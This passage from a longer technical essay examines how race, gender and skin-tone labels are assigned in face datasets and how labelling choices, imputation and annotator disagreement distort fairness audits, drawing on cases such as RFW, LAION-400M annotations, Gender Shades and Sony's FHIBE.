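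Statisticians can estimate how a group would divide under a new set of categories. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes a planned test that would compare answers under the 1997 and 2024 standards in a national survey. Dataset makers could similarly have annotators label a sample of faces under both the old and the new list. If 8 percent of the faces labelled "White" moved to the new category, a user could adjust the dataset's totals. The user still wouldn't know which faces to relabel, and the estimate would apply only to datasets with a similar mix of people and annotators.

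New labels should also go in a new column, with a new version number, so that they do not overwrite the old ones. A derived dataset should name the version it copied and keep the original image identifiers, so that its maintainers could then check which images the source had since removed.

### The case for keeping old labels

Crawford and Paglen object to erasing datasets completely, even though some old labels are very offensive. Developers have already trained systems on these datasets, and anyone investigating why such a system misjudges people may need to see its training labels. Deletion would also remove part of the history of AI. Monea could count the people in blackface among ImageNet's pictures of a "Black person" only because some of those pictures were still online.

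If someone changes a benchmark's labels without saying so, later researchers cannot reproduce the error rates in earlier papers or tell whether a system improved or the labels changed. An old label is also evidence of how people classified a face at a certain time, even when it describes the person poorly. A historian studying American ideas of whiteness would lose that evidence if a maintainer replaced every "White" label on a Middle Eastern face with the 2024 category.

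The argument is strongest for category lists, instructions and statistics, which an archive can publish without showing anyone's face. It is weaker for the photographs, because the woman labelled a "snob" gains nothing from helping historians and never agreed to do so. Yet Monea would not have discovered the blackface from a list of words. An archive could keep the pictures with their original labels, admit researchers who have a specific question, and refuse to release the files for training. Crawford and Paglen leave the details to future work. This arrangement would not affect copies already in circulation.

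## Recoding labels and what it does to results

Dataset makers and auditors often change labels without keeping the old ones in a separate column. They reduce several votes to one answer, merge groups, delete faces, or use software to fill in missing labels. Each kind of recoding can change the result of a bias audit, even when the pictures and the system being tested stay the same.

### Settling disagreement

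Each PubFig labelling job went to three workers, and Scheuerman and colleagues report that a label was used only if all three agreed. For FairFace, agreement between two of three was enough. The stricter rule discards more of the faces on which workers disagree.

Suppose three workers independently sort 1,000 faces into two groups. Each worker gives the more common answer 95 percent of the time for the 800 clear faces and 60 percent of the time for the 200 ambiguous ones. All three will agree on about 686 of the clear faces but only 56 of the ambiguous ones, so PubFig's rule of keeping only unanimous labels cuts the ambiguous share of the data from 20 percent to 7.5 percent. A majority vote keeps every face but gives the less common answer for about 35 percent of the ambiguous ones. Developers who test a system only on the unanimous faces will probably overestimate its accuracy, because faces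 that are hard for people to classify are often hard for software too.

The public records used for MORPH often had several pictures of one person, and for 33 people they listed different races on different pictures. The MORPH team gave some of these people the race listed on at least half of their pictures. For others, the team looked at each picture and assigned a race only if team members widely agreed. It labeled the rest "Other".

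Thirty-three people are too few to affect most statistics from a database of about 55,000 images. But the final labels alone don't show which people had inconsistent racial labels in the records, and those people would matter most to a study of racial classification. The "at least half" rule also doesn't determine a label for someone whose pictures divide evenly between two races.

### Merging and dropping groups

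Kärkkäinen and Joo merged FairFace's finer groups when they tested their model on datasets with fewer categories. Merging East Asian and Southeast Asian faces into "Asian" makes such a test possible, but it can hide a large difference between the two groups.

Suppose a face recognition system fails on 2 percent of 900 East Asian faces and 20 percent of 100 Southeast Asian faces. If both groups are relabeled "Asian", the 18 and 20 errors combine into an error rate of 3.8 percent. If the rate for white faces is 3.5 percent, an auditor would report near equality, although the system fails ten times as often for Southeast Asians as for East Asians. The merged rate also depends on the mix of faces, and with 500 from each group it would be 11 percent. Two auditors could therefore test the same system and disagree about how well it works for "Asian" people.

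Merging categories makes labels more reliable. The race classifier in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* did worst on East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, mainly because it confused the two. Those mistakes disappear if both groups share a label. An auditor who reports the merged rate and the separate rates, with a warning about the less reliable labels, lets readers see both the differences that merging hides and the uncertainty in the separate rates.

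Dropping a group hides more than merging does. If the auditor removes the 100 Southeast Asian faces, the reported error rate falls to 2 percent and the 20 errors on those faces are no longer counted. Kärkkäinen and Joo openly dropped the Pacific Islander and Native American categories. A rule that discards images when annotators disagree can have a similar effect without anyone choosing a group to remove, because annotators disagree more about some groups than others.

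### Labels assigned by software

Many datasets have no race labels to merge or drop until someone fills them in, which statisticians call imputation. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built RFW, the face recognition benchmark in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, by sorting celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M into four racial groups. They selected Asians and Indians by the nationality recorded in Freebase, and "Caucasian" and "African" people by the race that Face++ estimated from their pictures. They kept a person only if Face++ gave the same race for most of that person's images, and they hand-checked some of the images for which its confidence was low.

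RFW therefore defines its "Indian" group by nationality and its "African" group by how one piece of software classified people's faces. An Indian citizen would qualify as Indian whatever she looked like, but a British actor of Indian descent would not. Wang and colleagues kept people in the "African" group only if the software classified them that way consistently, so the group may lack the kinds of African faces that are difficult for software.

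Face++ was also one of the four commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested on RFW. The task was different, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, but a company may use related models for both tasks. Face++ was the most accurate of all the tested systems in every racial group. It might be a better product, or it might have benefited from being used to select the people in two of the groups. However, it was also the most accurate for Asians and Indians, whom it was not used to select.

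The racial gap also appears in systems other than Face++. Microsoft's system was right for 87.6 percent of "Caucasian" pairs and 75.8 percent of "African" pairs, and Baidu's for 89.1 and 78.0 percent. All these tests used deliberately difficult pairs, so the figures overstate how often the systems fail in ordinary use.

Software can also add labels to a dataset that people have already labelled. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a later team used software to label skin tone in FairFace's pictures, with only two values based on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. An auditor who uses that version combines race labels from online workers with skin-tone labels from a program, and the two sets will contain different mistakes.

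### How wrong group labels change a measured gap

Suppose an auditor compares a system's error rates for groups A and B, but some faces have the wrong group label. The standard for a correct label depends on the study, and might be self-report or the judgment of a particular set of observers. Let a and b be the true error rates for groups A and B. Let p be the share of faces labelled A that belong to A, and q the share of faces labelled B that belong to B.

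If the system's errors within each true group are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, each labelled group has a weighted average of the two true rates:

measured rate for label A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

measured rate for label B = q × b + (1 − q) × a

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

With perfect labels, p + q − 1 is 1 and the measured gap is correct. If p and q are both 0.5, the labels carry no information about group membership and the measured gap is zero. In between, the measured gap is smaller than the true one. The table shows an example with true error rates of 20 percent for A and 5 percent for B, where p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

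| Faces | True group A | True group B | Total errors | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled A | 900, with 180 errors | 100, with 5 errors | 185 | 18.5% |
| 1,000 labelled B | 200, with 40 errors | 800, with 40 errors | 80 | 8.0% |

The true gap is 15 percentage points, but the auditor measures 10.5, which is 0.7 times as large. The ratio is also understated. The system fails four times as often for A as for B, but the auditor measures a ratio of about 2.3.

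Lamy, Zhong and colleagues proved the same relation for training in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). Developers can require a model to keep the gap between two groups below some limit. If they want a true gap of no more than 5 points and their labels have the accuracy in the table, they need to set the limit at 3.5 points. With a limit of 5, the true gap could be just over 7. Lamy and colleagues propose estimating the label error rates from the data, tightening the limit accordingly and then using any ordinary method for fair training. Their proof covers two groups. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) offers a method for several attributes with more than two groups each.

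The values p and q are the shares of each labelled group that are correct, so they depend on group size as well as on the labeller's accuracy. Suppose 500 people in a collection of 10,000 belong to group A and the rest to group B, and a classifier labels 95 percent of each group correctly. It labels 475 members of A correctly, but it also gives the label A to 475 of the 9,500 members of B. So only half the people labelled A belong to it, and a true 15-point gap between the groups appears as about 7.5 points.

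*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) extends this reasoning to several groups and to regression, which estimates group differences while holding other factors constant. The result for each labelled group mixes the true results for everyone given that label. If 60 percent of the faces labelled Latino belong to Latino people, 25 percent to white people and 15 percent to Southeast Asians, the "Latino" error rate is an average over all three groups.

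### When label errors and system errors go together

The formula holds only if the mislabelled members of a group are no harder for the system than the others. That is often unlikely with faces. Khan and Fu found that classifiers agreed much less about Ethiopian faces than about Gambian ones, perhaps because their training data contained few East Africans. A face recognition system that had seen few East Africans would probably do badly on the same people.

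In an invented example, Group A has 1,000 members. The system fails on 10 percent of the 800 whose faces are typical of its training data and on 60 percent of the other 200, so its error rate for the group is 20 percent. Group B has 800 members and an error rate of 5 percent. Annotators label everyone correctly except the 200 atypical members of A, whom they place in B.

| Labelled group | Members | Errors | Measured error rate |
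|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 typical members of A | 80 | 10% |
| B | 800 members of B and 200 atypical members of A | 40 + 120 | 16% |

Here p is 1 and q is 0.8, so the formula predicts a gap of 12 points. The system is really 15 points worse for group A, but the auditor finds that it is 6 points worse for group B, even though the labels are right for 1,600 of 1,800 people.

Labelling errors that are related to the outcome can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a lending example. In a rich neighbourhood, 70 residents belong to race A and 30 to race B, and in a poor one the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B get loans, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race labels all the rich residents A and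 all the poor residents B, and measures a gap of 100 points. The formula would have predicted 16 points, but it fails here because neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan.

In an image dataset, clothes could have the same effect as the neighbourhood. Freeman and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to see a racially ambiguous face as Black when it appeared above a janitor's uniform. If a program that ranks job applicants' photographs gives lower scores to people in uniforms, some white applicants in uniform will be mislabelled as Black and given lower scores, so the measured gap between Black and white applicants will be too large.

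Xin and colleagues compared self-reported race with race guessed from names and addresses, using North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance prices by postal area. The guesses were wrong more often in some kinds of area than in others, and this pattern was still related to prices after the researchers controlled for other factors. Using the guesses made some racial differences look too small and others too large.

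If an auditor can't justify an assumption about how the errors are related, the data may be consistent with very different gaps in error rates between the groups. Suppose the auditor has the earlier table, with 185 errors among faces labelled A and 80 among faces labelled B, and knows p and q but not which faces are mislabelled. If every error fell on a true member of A, the error rate would be 24 percent for A and zero for B. If as many errors as possible fell on members of B, the rates would be about 8 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 24 points against A to 12 points against B.

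Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the narrowest such range that the data allow. They consider the common case in which one dataset records decisions but not race, and another records race but not decisions. They prove that such data can't establish a single figure for the gap unless unrealistically strong conditions hold, and they recommend reporting the whole range. A better predictor of race, or a defensible extra assumption, narrows the range. A range that excludes zero is strong evidence of a disparity, but one like the range above is not enough for an auditor to draw a conclusion.

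### Two hundred million machine labels

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers far more people than human annotators could label. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web images and their captions, which developers have used to train image generators and other models. In 2022 the researchers were able to download about 376 million of the images. A detection program found 276.8 million boxes that seemed to contain a person. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels for smaller boxes did not reliably match human judgments, which left 199.9 million.

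To get training data for a race classifier, the researchers searched the captions for country names and other words associated with each of seven groups. Making these word lists involved decisions about race. For example, they counted Sudan as Black rather than Middle Eastern, and added the United States to the Black list to include African Americans. They then took a million boxes per group, asked three vision-language models to label each one, and kept a box only if all three labels matched the group suggested by the caption.

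This rule is even stricter than PubFig's. It kept 33.5 percent of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7 percent of those for "Latino". The researchers then chose 25,000 images from each group, but the Latino images came from the small fraction that were easy for three models to recognise. The classifier trained on these images was 87.3 percent accurate on test images chosen by the same rule. That figure doesn't measure how well it labels the other 97 percent of Latino candidates, though some of those pictures may not show Latino people, since a caption that mentions "Mexico" may describe a tourist.

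Two human annotators also labelled 648 images. On race, the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.638 on average, compared with 0.654). This is good evidence that the classifier labels people much as these two annotators would. The evidence is weaker for particular groups, which averaged fewer than 100 images each. The annotators often disagreed with each other, and with the classifier, over the labels for white, Latino and Middle Eastern people. On gender, the classifier never confused "male" with "female", but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

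The researchers then labelled every box. About 42 percent were labelled as men and 35 percent as women. About 28 percent were labelled "White", roughly four times as many as the next group, "Black". More than half had no race label because the classifier found no clear cues, so white people made up more than half of those with a race label. The true white share is probably higher, since the classifier labelled white people "unclear" more often than others. Accepting only confident labels increased the white share further.

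In images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief" or "terrorist", men appeared 57 percent more often than in the dataset as a whole. People labelled Black appeared 51 percent more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern 206 percent more often. People labelled White or East Asian appeared 22 percent less often.

Labelling errors could account for some of the Middle Eastern figure. The classifier learned the label "Middle Eastern" partly from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many news pictures from those countries show soldiers or weapons. It also used images of the whole person, including clothes. It may therefore be more likely to label an ambiguous man Middle Eastern if he is holding a gun, and pictures of armed men are more likely to have captions about crime. Cropping a sample of the crime-related pictures to the face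 and labelling them again could test this. A difference as large as 206 percent is unlikely to come only from such errors, but its exact size is uncertain.

The researchers also used the labels to compare gender bias in a dataset with gender bias in models trained on similar data. For many words, including occupations, they calculated how often the pictures showed women and compared this with how strongly a model associated the word with women. A linear prediction from the dataset's bias accounted for about 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' bias across words. A similar test for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

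For one of the models, the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers had to label the gender of the people it generated. They used InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that also produced the dataset's gender labels. If InternVL3-2B tends to label anyone in a hard hat as male, it will do so in both sets of pictures and make the dataset and the generator look more alike. The effect is probably small here, because the researchers kept only generated pictures with one person of clear gender, but using different labellers for the dataset and the generated pictures would have removed the doubt.

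### Audits of image generators

Auditors of image generators depend on imputed labels because a generated person can't report an identity. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt. DeepFace labelled race and gender, and a separate program measured skin colour after adjusting for lighting. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Balestri's percentages for the six Fitzpatrick skin types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

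| Out of 1,600 pictures | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 1,499 | 470 |
| Labelled White | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| Labelled Black | 0 | 38 |
| Skin measured as type V or VI | about 33 | 0 |
| Skin measured as type IV | about 212 | about 4 |

The gender result is too large for labelling mistakes to explain, because strangers and software usually agree about the gender of a clearly visible face. GPT Image's output also changed with the wording, from 99 percent men for "a human being" to 27.5 percent for "someone".

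The race labels are harder to interpret. DeepFace labelled about 96 percent of one generator's pictures and 97 percent of the other's as White, but the measured skin colours differed greatly. For the prompt "a person", about 71 percent of Gemini's pictures showed skin of type III or darker, compared with about 6 percent of GPT Image's. White people can have type III skin, so DeepFace's labels aren't necessarily wrong, but the single label "White" doesn't show this difference.

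The two measures contradict each other more directly at the dark end of the skin-tone scale. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT Image's pictures Black, but at least 34 of them had measured skin of type III or lighter. It labelled none of Gemini's pictures Black, including the 33 or so with the darkest skin. DeepFace may have misjudged race, the lighting adjustment may have distorted skin colour, or some faces may have combined light skin with features that DeepFace associates with Black people. Balestri also notes that blush and warm make-up affected the measurements for women. To settle the question, people would have to look at the pictures, which Balestri has published.

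Balestri describes the race and gender labels as consistent proxies, not ground truth. They are consistent in that the same program, DeepFace, labelled every picture, but it may still make different mistakes with different generators. If one generator draws Latino people in a way that DeepFace classifies correctly and the other does not, the labels will show a difference in how often Latino people appear when the real difference is in how they look.

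*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) relies less on race labels because it compares pictures before and after a change. The study used 84 FairFace portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Three image editors each applied 20 instructions to every portrait, such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner, which gave 5,040 edited portraits. Two vision-language models then scored how much the skin tone, apparent race and other traits had changed. The study found lighter skin in 72 to 75 percent of the edited portraits of Indian and Black people, against 44 percent for white people.

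Three human raters checked each of 1,000 outputs. They also saw significant differences in skin tone by race, which supports the direction of the result, but they saw much less lightening overall. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, the models' average scores for 500 unmodified instructions were 3.64, 3.46 and 3.59 for the three editors, while the humans' were 3.22, 3.18 and 3.19. The models' scores therefore showed about three times as much lightening. Seo and colleagues recommend using the models' scores to compare groups, not as definite labels for individual pictures. The comparison also uses only 12 portraits per race, so a few unusual ones could affect it.

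### When the labeller and the generator share stereotypes

Image generators and classifiers both learn from web images, and may learn the same narrow range of appearances for a group. An audit that uses a classifier to label generated people then partly measures how closely those people match the appearances the classifier learned to associate with each group.

Suppose human viewers would take 200 of the people in 1,000 generated pictures to be Latino. The classifier labels 120 of them Latino and the other 80 White, so the audit reports a Latino share of 12 percent. The developer then changes the generator. It still produces 200 such people, but nearly all of them now have the same dark hair and light brown skin. The classifier labels 190 of them Latino, and the reported share rises to 19 percent. The audit shows an improvement in representation, although the number of Latino people is unchanged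 and they look more stereotyped. A developer who used this score as a target would have a reason to make the faces less varied.

Agreement between several models does not necessarily remove the problem. The LAION researchers chose three models with different components and training data so that they would not all make the same mistakes for the same reasons. That protects against one model's peculiarities but not against a stereotype common to most web images. Human annotators may share that stereotype, so a high κ between people and a classifier can't rule it out.

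A labeller that shares most viewers' stereotypes is suitable for testing whether those viewers would see a generator's doctors as white men. It is also suitable for comparing two prompts if the faces are otherwise similar. It is a poor tool for finding out whether a generator shows the variety within a group, because it is most likely to assign faces that don't fit the group's stereotype to another group.

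### Keeping more information about each label

The simplest remedy for the problems of aggregation is to publish every annotator's vote. A user could then apply both PubFig's unanimous rule and FairFace's majority rule to the same faces and see whether the result changes. The votes also show which faces annotators disagreed about, though they can't correct a view that all the annotators share.

Votes can also serve as probabilistic labels. If seven of ten annotators call a face Black and three call it Latino, an auditor can count it as 0.7 of a Black face and 0.3 of a Latino one. Chen and colleagues propose similar weighting for race guessed from an address. In their lending example, each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A, and each resident of the poor one as 0.3. The estimated approval rates are 70 and 30 percent, which gives the correct gap of 40 points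 instead of 100.

Weighting works there because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike. It fails if outcomes differ by group among people with the same probability of belonging to each group. If the votes for every face in a test were split evenly between two groups, the weighted error rates would be identical, however differently the system treated the groups. Vote shares also measure how people are perceived, which can differ from their background. In the multiracial part of the Chicago Face Database, about 10 percent of votes were for "Biracial or Multiracial", although everyone pictured had a mixed background.

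Another option is to report results under several codings. IBM's Diversity in Faces makes this easier because, according to Scheuerman and colleagues, it includes both an automated gender estimate and human gender labels for each image, along with skin colour and several facial measurements. An auditor could calculate the error rate for women once with the automated estimates and once with the human labels, and report East and Southeast Asians both separately and together. If the conclusion holds under every reasonable coding, readers can have more confidence in it. Such checks matter in practice because, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the way an institution obtains or loses group labels can change which method for reducing bias an audit recommends, as well as the size of the gap.

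None of these methods shows how often the labels match people's own answers. For that, the auditor needs self-reported labels for at least a random sample of the people pictured. If the auditor asks 200 people labelled A and 200 labelled B, and finds that 90 percent of the A labels and 80 percent of the B labels are right, the shrinking factor is 0.7, with a margin of error of about 0.07. A measured gap of 10.5 points then corresponds to a true gap between roughly 13.6 and 16.7 points. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the measured gap.

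The auditor can also use the sample to test the assumption behind that correction. In the example with atypical faces, the auditor would find that the system failed on 60 percent of the mislabelled members of group A and 10 percent of the others, and would know not to use the formula. A sample of volunteers may not reveal this, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

A small sample gives imprecise results, but statisticians can combine it with the rest of the data. Gao and Gronsbell (2025) did this for two medical audits in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, reducing the variance of the estimates by about half compared with using the small sample alone. They knew every patient's group but lacked the correct diagnosis for most, so their method doesn't apply directly to missing race labels. The principle is similar, though, in that the larger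 dataset makes the estimate more precise while the small sample guards against bias.

Makers of datasets like FairFace can't easily collect such a sample, because they don't know who the people in the Flickr photographs are. They and the datasets' users can at least describe the labels accurately. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace to compare error rates, calls the groups "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" as a reminder that outside annotators supplied the labels.

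## Self-reported identity, ancestry and skin tone as alternatives

Dataset makers can avoid guessing people's race and gender by asking the people pictured, or by labelling something a picture shows more directly, such as skin tone. They can also compare faces without naming any groups.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on people with different skin tones. It used skin tone instead of race labels because people within one racial category can look very different, and the categories vary between countries and over time. Skin tone was also a plausible cause of errors, since default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

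Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations' average skin colours were near opposite ends of the range. Three annotators labelled each face on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist chose the final label. Because a label based on a photograph can easily be one step off, the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". They based the gender labels on names, titles and appearance. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

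| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the last row would not know that IBM's service misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. The tests date from April and May 2017, so they do not measure how current products perform.

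The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, which could have caused part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members and consistent photographs. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 10 percent, but the difference is still too large to be chance.

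It is less clear that skin tone itself caused the errors. By the published percentages, about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, so skin tone largely coincided with continent. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the services' training data. An audit would need labels for both skin tone and ancestry to separate these explanations.

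### Skin-tone scales and measured colour

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created his scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and the first version covered only white people. Three of the current scale's six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves few distinctions for everyone else. In 2022 Google released the Monk scale, ten colour swatches that it designed with the sociologist Ellis Monk to represent a broader range of people.

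Software can instead calculate skin colour from an image's pixels. A common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b* is the colour's position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, object that the formula leads to systematic errors because it ignores the balance between red and green.

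The angle also depends heavily on lighting. A patch of skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45 degrees. If the person steps into shade and L* falls to 55 while b* stays the same, the ITA drops to 18 degrees, although the skin hasn't changed. Measurement works well with a calibrated camera or a device that reads colour directly from the skin, but neither can help with a photograph found on the web. Matias and colleagues note that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale, the darkest, may look like step 3 under intense light.

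### How far annotators agree about skin tone

Matias and colleagues assembled 42,313 images of 3,564 people from existing datasets, including FairFace, and gave each person one label on the Monk scale. An expert annotator labelled everyone, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each step. The annotators had instructions to ignore race and lighting, and saw reference faces in different lighting next to the pictures.

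On average, pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step for 38.8 percent of people and came within one step for 88 percent. Random guessing would give 10 percent and 28 percent. The labels are therefore good enough to compare people at step 2 with those at step 8, but not people at step 5 with those at step 6.

The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure can count small disagreements less heavily than large ones. The value is high partly because the people in the dataset are spread evenly across all ten steps, and annotators can easily tell very light skin from very dark skin. Agreement would probably be lower on a typical dataset, where most people fall in the middle of the scale.

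The design of the task also affects the labels. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to rate skin tone on a continuous line with swatches from either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale underneath. The line ran from light to dark in half the versions of the task and from dark to light in the other half. The pictures were either portraits or medical photographs of skin with little or no face visible. Annotators marked a range rather than a point, so the researchers could measure how unsure each person was as well as how much people disagreed.

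Annotators agreed significantly more about portraits than about patches of skin. The direction of the scale changed how wide a range they marked, but not how much they agreed. Neither the choice of scale nor the annotator's own skin tone had a significant overall effect, but the experiment could have missed such effects because 78 percent of the annotators were white and it used only 23 pictures.

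Annotators agreed more about skin tone in portraits, but their ratings were not necessarily more accurate. Barrett and colleagues point out that seeing a face may lead annotators to consider race, so they may agree partly because they associate the same tones with the same races.

A similar doubt applies to software that classifies skin tone. Matias and colleagues trained a classifier, SkinToneNet, which came within one step of the labeled skin tone for 87 percent of test images. It did better with the whole image than with the skin alone, and the researchers suggest that the surroundings help it allow for lighting. They also found that the face and nearby skin influenced it most, so it is unlikely to be using the background as a shortcut, but it could still be using facial features associated with race.

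Matias and colleagues also found a reason to distrust the near-perfect accuracy that some earlier papers reported. When pictures of the same person could appear in both the training and test data, SkinToneNet's average accuracy across the ten steps was about 90 percent. The same model scored 36 percent on people who were not in the training data, so it had apparently learned to recognise individuals.

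When the researchers ran the properly trained version on widely used face datasets, they found few people at steps 6 to 10 in any of them, including FairFace, which is balanced across seven races. The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier is often one step off, but the result illustrates that balancing racial labels does not balance skin tones.

### What skin tone cannot show about race

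Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their labelling process in detail, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four papers used racial terms as tone labels, and one of these used "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". Such labels have all the problems of race labels, and calling them "skin tone" makes those problems harder to notice.

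Even accurate skin tone labels leave out much of what people use to judge race. A Tamil woman and a Black American woman may both be step 7 on the Monk scale but differ in hair and facial features, and strangers may treat them differently. An error rate for step 7 would count them together. A light-skinned Black man would fall in the lighter group, even if employers who see his photograph discriminate against him for being Black.

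Skin tone labels also capture differences among people who share a race label. Monk's research, which Barrett and colleagues cite, links darker skin to harsher sentencing in the United States. An audit that compares only Black and white people cannot detect a system that treats darker-skinned Black people worse than lighter-skinned ones.

### FHIBE: paying people and asking them

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more expensive approach. The dataset, FHIBE, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony AI paid data vendors to recruit people who would submit pictures of themselves, agree to publication and describe themselves. The people pictured earned a median of 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

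FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender or sex. People could choose one or more of "she", "he", "they" and "ze", or answer "none of the above" or "prefer not to say". In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that people disclose pronouns publicly more often, and that pronouns reveal less about someone's identity, history or biology. This matters because anyone who accepts the terms of use can download the faces and labels together.

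People reported ancestry instead of race, choosing one or more regions from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and could add subregions such as "Eastern Africa". Xiang and colleagues explain in their paper's supplement that no racial scheme works consistently around the world and that some countries restrict the collection of racial data. They accept that ancestry is complicated too, since some people don't know their family background and others have ties to many places.

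These answers can't simply be converted into races. The table shows how some people might reply.

| Person | Possible FHIBE ancestry | 2024 US category |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, born in Cairo to Egyptian parents | Northern Africa | Middle Eastern or North African |
| A man with Lebanese parents | Western Asia | Middle Eastern or North African |
| A Black American with distant African ancestors | Western Africa, Northern America or both | Black |
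| A white South African | Southern Africa, Western Europe or both | White |

Xiang and colleagues count each person in every region that person chose, and they count anyone who chose only "Africa" in every African subregion. A Kenyan man who skipped the optional subregion question would therefore contribute to the results for Western Africa.

FHIBE also has two skin tone labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, one for the person's natural tone and one for how their skin appears in the picture. Specialists who checked a sample of pictures agreed with the apparent tone label only about half the time (scores of 0.53 and 0.48 for the two vendors checked, where 1 is full agreement). Self-report therefore does not make apparent tone reliable, because the person pictured also has to judge the lighting.

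### Consent and cost

People can withdraw from FHIBE at any time and keep their payment. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony then publishes a new version without their pictures and emails every user asking them to delete the old one. Xiang and colleagues promise to replace a withdrawn image with a similar one where possible. But withdrawal can't undo published research or software others have already developed, and it relies on users to delete their copies.

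Sony's legal and practical rules also limited who could take part. Hutiri and Hoag list residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington state, mainland China and countries under US sanctions as ineligible. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. FHIBE is therefore more representative of English-speaking online workers than of their countries' populations.

The vendors collected 28,703 images for almost US$308,500, an average of US$10.75 each. Sony rejected nearly two thirds of them, so each published image cost about US$30. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about US$450,000 more. This raised the total to about US$74 per published image, not counting the work of 25 staff members. At US$30 per image, a dataset as large as FairFace would cost more than US$3 million before those fixed costs.

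Payment also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because the person who submitted them might not have been the person pictured. They then searched online by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, which suggests that about 3.5 percent of the remaining people were suspect. When someone submits pictures of another person, the label is a stranger's claim, even though it is recorded as self-reported. Vendors paid more for people from groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to lie about the labels that were most needed.

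### Hairstyles, ancestry and a conflict with FACET

Because FHIBE records hair separately from pronouns, Xiang and colleagues could test how much a model relies on hair to infer gender. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and gave it captions that called the person male, female or gender-neutral, or did not mention gender. A caption that did not mention gender scored highest for 69 percent of images of people who use "he", but only 38 percent of images of people who use "she". CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit a gender stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he".

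Observed labels could have hidden these errors. If annotators had also taken a long-haired man for a woman, the audit would have counted CLIP's mistake as correct.

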